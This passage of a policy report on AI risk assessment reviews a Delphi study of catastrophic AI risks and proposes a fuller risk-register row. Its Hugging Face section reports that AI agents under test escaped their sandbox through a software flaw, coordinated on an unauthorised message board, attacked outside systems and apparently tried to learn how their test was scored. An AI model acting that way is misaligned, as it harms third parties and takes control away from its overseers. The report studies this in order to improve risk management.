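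None of the three states a minimum probability, although the word "material" may imply one. SB 53 also doesn't define "foreseeable". A court would probably judge foreseeability after a disaster, when the warning signs look clearer than they did beforehand, as in Fischhoff's experiments. A developer's best defence would be a dated record of the scenarios it considered and its reasons for each rating, which a coloured square on a risk matrix doesn't provide.

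### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Assessors can find ready-made likelihoods for AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They questioned 272 AI specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

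The experts answered once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures. Without new safeguards, the average chance of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks and at least 10% for 18 of them. These are four of the five that the experts rated most severe:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical measures |
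|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

A matrix with the British likelihood bands would put all 24 risks in the same cell (5–25% likelihood, highest impact), so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

The form the experts filled in may have affected these figures. Someone with no idea how to answer might divide the points equally, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest average of 21.5%. Partition dependence would pull every answer towards that 20%. If it moved answers one fifth of the way, as assumed in the port example, an expert who privately believed 1% would write 4.8%, and one who believed 10% would write 12%. That could explain why even the mildest risk came out above 5%.

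This is one interpretation of the results, because Saeri and colleagues did not test other layouts, though they accept that framing effects may have influenced the answers. If the experts had simply divided the points equally, the average severity would have been 3 on the scale of 1 to 5. The top three risks averaged 3.49, so the experts must have moved points away from the milder levels. The layout would therefore have affected the size of the percentages more than the order of the risks. The organisers could test this by giving half of a future panel a form that divides the catastrophic level in two. An equal split would then put a third of the points on catastrophe, so a large rise in the share given to catastrophe would show that the layout matters.

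Catastrophic harm also didn't have to come from a single event. In a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI-related harms already exceeded $10 billion a year. A harm costing $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years, so an expert who added up the losses could call it catastrophic without imagining anything new. The scale also had no level between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round up or down.

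Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Some experts had volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. The published figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues also cite forecasting tournaments in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow the same curve as terrorist attacks, but if they did, a disaster 800 times as deadly would be more than 10,000 times as rare, and the difference in thresholds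 could account for the whole gap between the estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for epidemics are a closer comparison. Its 2025 panel gave a 0.3% chance for 2028, which comes to about 1.5% over five years if the annual chance stays the same. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks is 21%. That figure should be higher because the Delphi category is much broader, including hacking and weapons built by states. But the Delphi threshold is 1 million deaths, compared with the panel's 100,000, and breadth alone seems unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference.

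Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks that reached 10% into a single probability, because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% if the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, but 21.5% if the other catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one.

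The study's main policy conclusion is that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. The conclusion would probably hold even after a large correction for the layout, because a 1% chance of a million deaths is still far more risk than engineers would accept from a dam.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The break-in makes it possible to check whether existing risk registers had included such an event.

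According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a software storage system they could reach from the sandbox, and used it to get online. They then attacked Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted several days.

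According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. The new British register had come out on 14 July. The nearest entries in the public documents were:

| Document | Nearest entry | Rating |
|---|---|---|
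| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Cybersecurity | "High" or "critical" if a model's skills pass set thresholds |
| The same framework's research categories | Evading safeguards; acting for a long time without human direction | No thresholds |
| SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Cyberattack without human oversight; evading the developer's control | Counts only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
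| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; loss of control | No probability in the announcement |
| British AI risk register | Loss of control | Not public |
| British national register, July 2026 | Cyber attacks | 5–25%, moderate impact |

People had thought of the separate elements of this attack, as officials had before September 2001. But OpenAI had put hacking skill and evading safeguards in separate categories, and none of these public lists described agents escaping from a test and attacking another company. Most attention was on what outsiders might do with a released model, whereas this attack came from inside a laboratory before release. OpenAI says its public products' safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but it wasn't using them in the test.

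Earlier, in May, agents had also used Artifactory in unexpected ways to send each other messages, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Either event could have served as an indicator if someone had already written an escape scenario and listed its steps. The caution about hindsight still applies, because strange behaviour during tests may have seemed routine. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model games its test instead of doing the task, a common problem.

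The damage was presumably far below the thresholds in OpenAI's framework and SB 53, so the event hardly counts on those scales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles such incidents better, by estimating how likely each fault was to damage the reactor core. AI developers could do the same for an escape by asking what else would have had to go wrong for it to cause a disaster. Their answers would be rougher, because they know less than reactor engineers about which safeguards would have held.

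Officials using the British method would also struggle to classify the event, because it looks like an attack but OpenAI says nobody intended it. They would have to choose between the two-year period for malicious risks and the five-year period for accidents, and decide whose intent to assess. The agents' motive was also easy to get wrong. The day after OpenAI's admission, Willison wrote that the model had broken in to steal the test's answers, but METR later concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

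California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes to trial, the company's internal records of what it expected may matter more than its published categories.

### Rewriting one row

A national register might describe the danger of AI-assisted computer worms like this:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Owner | Countermeasures |
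|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyber attack | 4 (5–25%) | 4 | Severe | Cyber security department | Software updates, backups |

Nobody can tell from this row what would count as the attack, when it might happen or why the likelihood is 4. A fuller version for 2027 could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | At least one worm causes $10 billion or more in damage worldwide during 2027 |
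| Scenario | A moderately skilled criminal group uses a freely downloadable AI model to make a tool for breaking into Windows computers, then releases a worm that destroys files |
| Steps | Get the break-in tool; build and release the worm; infect computers faster than their owners can protect them; destroy the data |
| Other routes | A leaked or purchased tool; a state attacker; AI agents acting without instructions; a route nobody has listed |
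| Reference class | Worms that caused about $10 billion in damage: one between 2009 and 2025, or 6% a year |
| Range | 8% to 21% |
| Dissent | Superforecasters at the low end, cybersecurity experts at the high end, each with their reasons |
| Indicators | A downloadable model that makes such tools reliably; a theft of tools from an intelligence agency; a harmless worm that spreads by itself through updated computers |
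| Owner | One named official in the cyber security department |
| Review | 1 March 2027, or within a week of any indicator |

The event description doesn't mention AI, because naming a cause can raise people's estimates even though it makes the event narrower. Leaving AI out also makes the forecast easier to check, since investigators may never learn how the attackers made their tools. The scenario helps people find the steps and indicators, but the estimate doesn't depend on every detail coming true.

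AI mostly changes the first step, getting the break-in tool, so a better model is a reason to re-estimate that step, not the whole row. The row lists other routes because the 2017 attackers used leaked tools instead of making their own. It includes AI agents that act without instructions because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also warns in its report that attackers may start using groups of autonomous agents. The last entry is for any route nobody has listed, since the mechanics gave too little weight to whatever their fault tree left out.

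There are few comparable past events. WannaCry and NotPetya both depended on the same leak, so the record looks more like one bad year than a steady rate. One event in 17 years gives a probability of about 6% for the next year by simple division, or about 8% with the Jeffreys prior, and officials could defend either figure.

The range comes from the GovAI survey of worm risk, whose respondents gave estimates with and without the new AI capability. The combined estimate for either group is:

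chance of the capability × estimate with it + (1 − chance of the capability) × estimate without it

If the chance that a freely downloadable model has the capability in 2027 is 30%, an invented figure that needs its own forecast, the results are:

- superforecasters: 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% = 8%
- experts: 0.3 × 41% + 0.7 × 12% = 21%

The survey was about 2026, so using it for 2027 is another assumption. Both figures are in the 5–25% band, which means the original row would have hidden the disagreement. A defence that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion loss breaks even at a 10% chance of that loss. It is worth buying on the experts' figure but not on the superforecasters'.

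An official could average the two figures and get 14.5%, but earlier results don't show that either group deserves more trust. Recording why each group gave its figure is more useful, because readers can judge the reasons. The weakness of Israel's devil's advocate was disagreement without reasons. If the groups differ mainly over how quickly companies install updates, for example, the department can collect evidence on that.

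The indicators come from the second of the four steps against surprise attack, and each should be rare unless the danger is growing. The first indicator also has an estimate set in advance. If a downloadable model reliably makes such tools, the chance of the capability becomes 100% and the range rises to 15–41%, so people can act on the news without first debating what it means.

A single official owns the row because shared responsibility can mean that nobody acts. Experts in the Delphi study gave the most responsibility for AI risks to developers, governments and regulators, and rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues suggest that developers and governments may weaken each other's efforts instead of making up for each other's failures, for example when companies press for lighter regulation. The owner can't control what developers release, but can ask them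 for test results and warn companies to update their computers.

The review date is close because forecasts of AI capability go out of date quickly, as the worm survey's forecasts did within a year. The British government has also moved from a fixed cycle to updating its internal assessments whenever the evidence changes.

At the end of 2027 someone can check whether the event happened, but a single year without it would do little to show whether 8% or 21% was the better estimate. The owner could add questions that can be answered sooner, such as whether a downloadable model will pass a particular hacking test by June. A row like this takes days of work, so it makes sense only for the few risks where a different estimate would change a decision.
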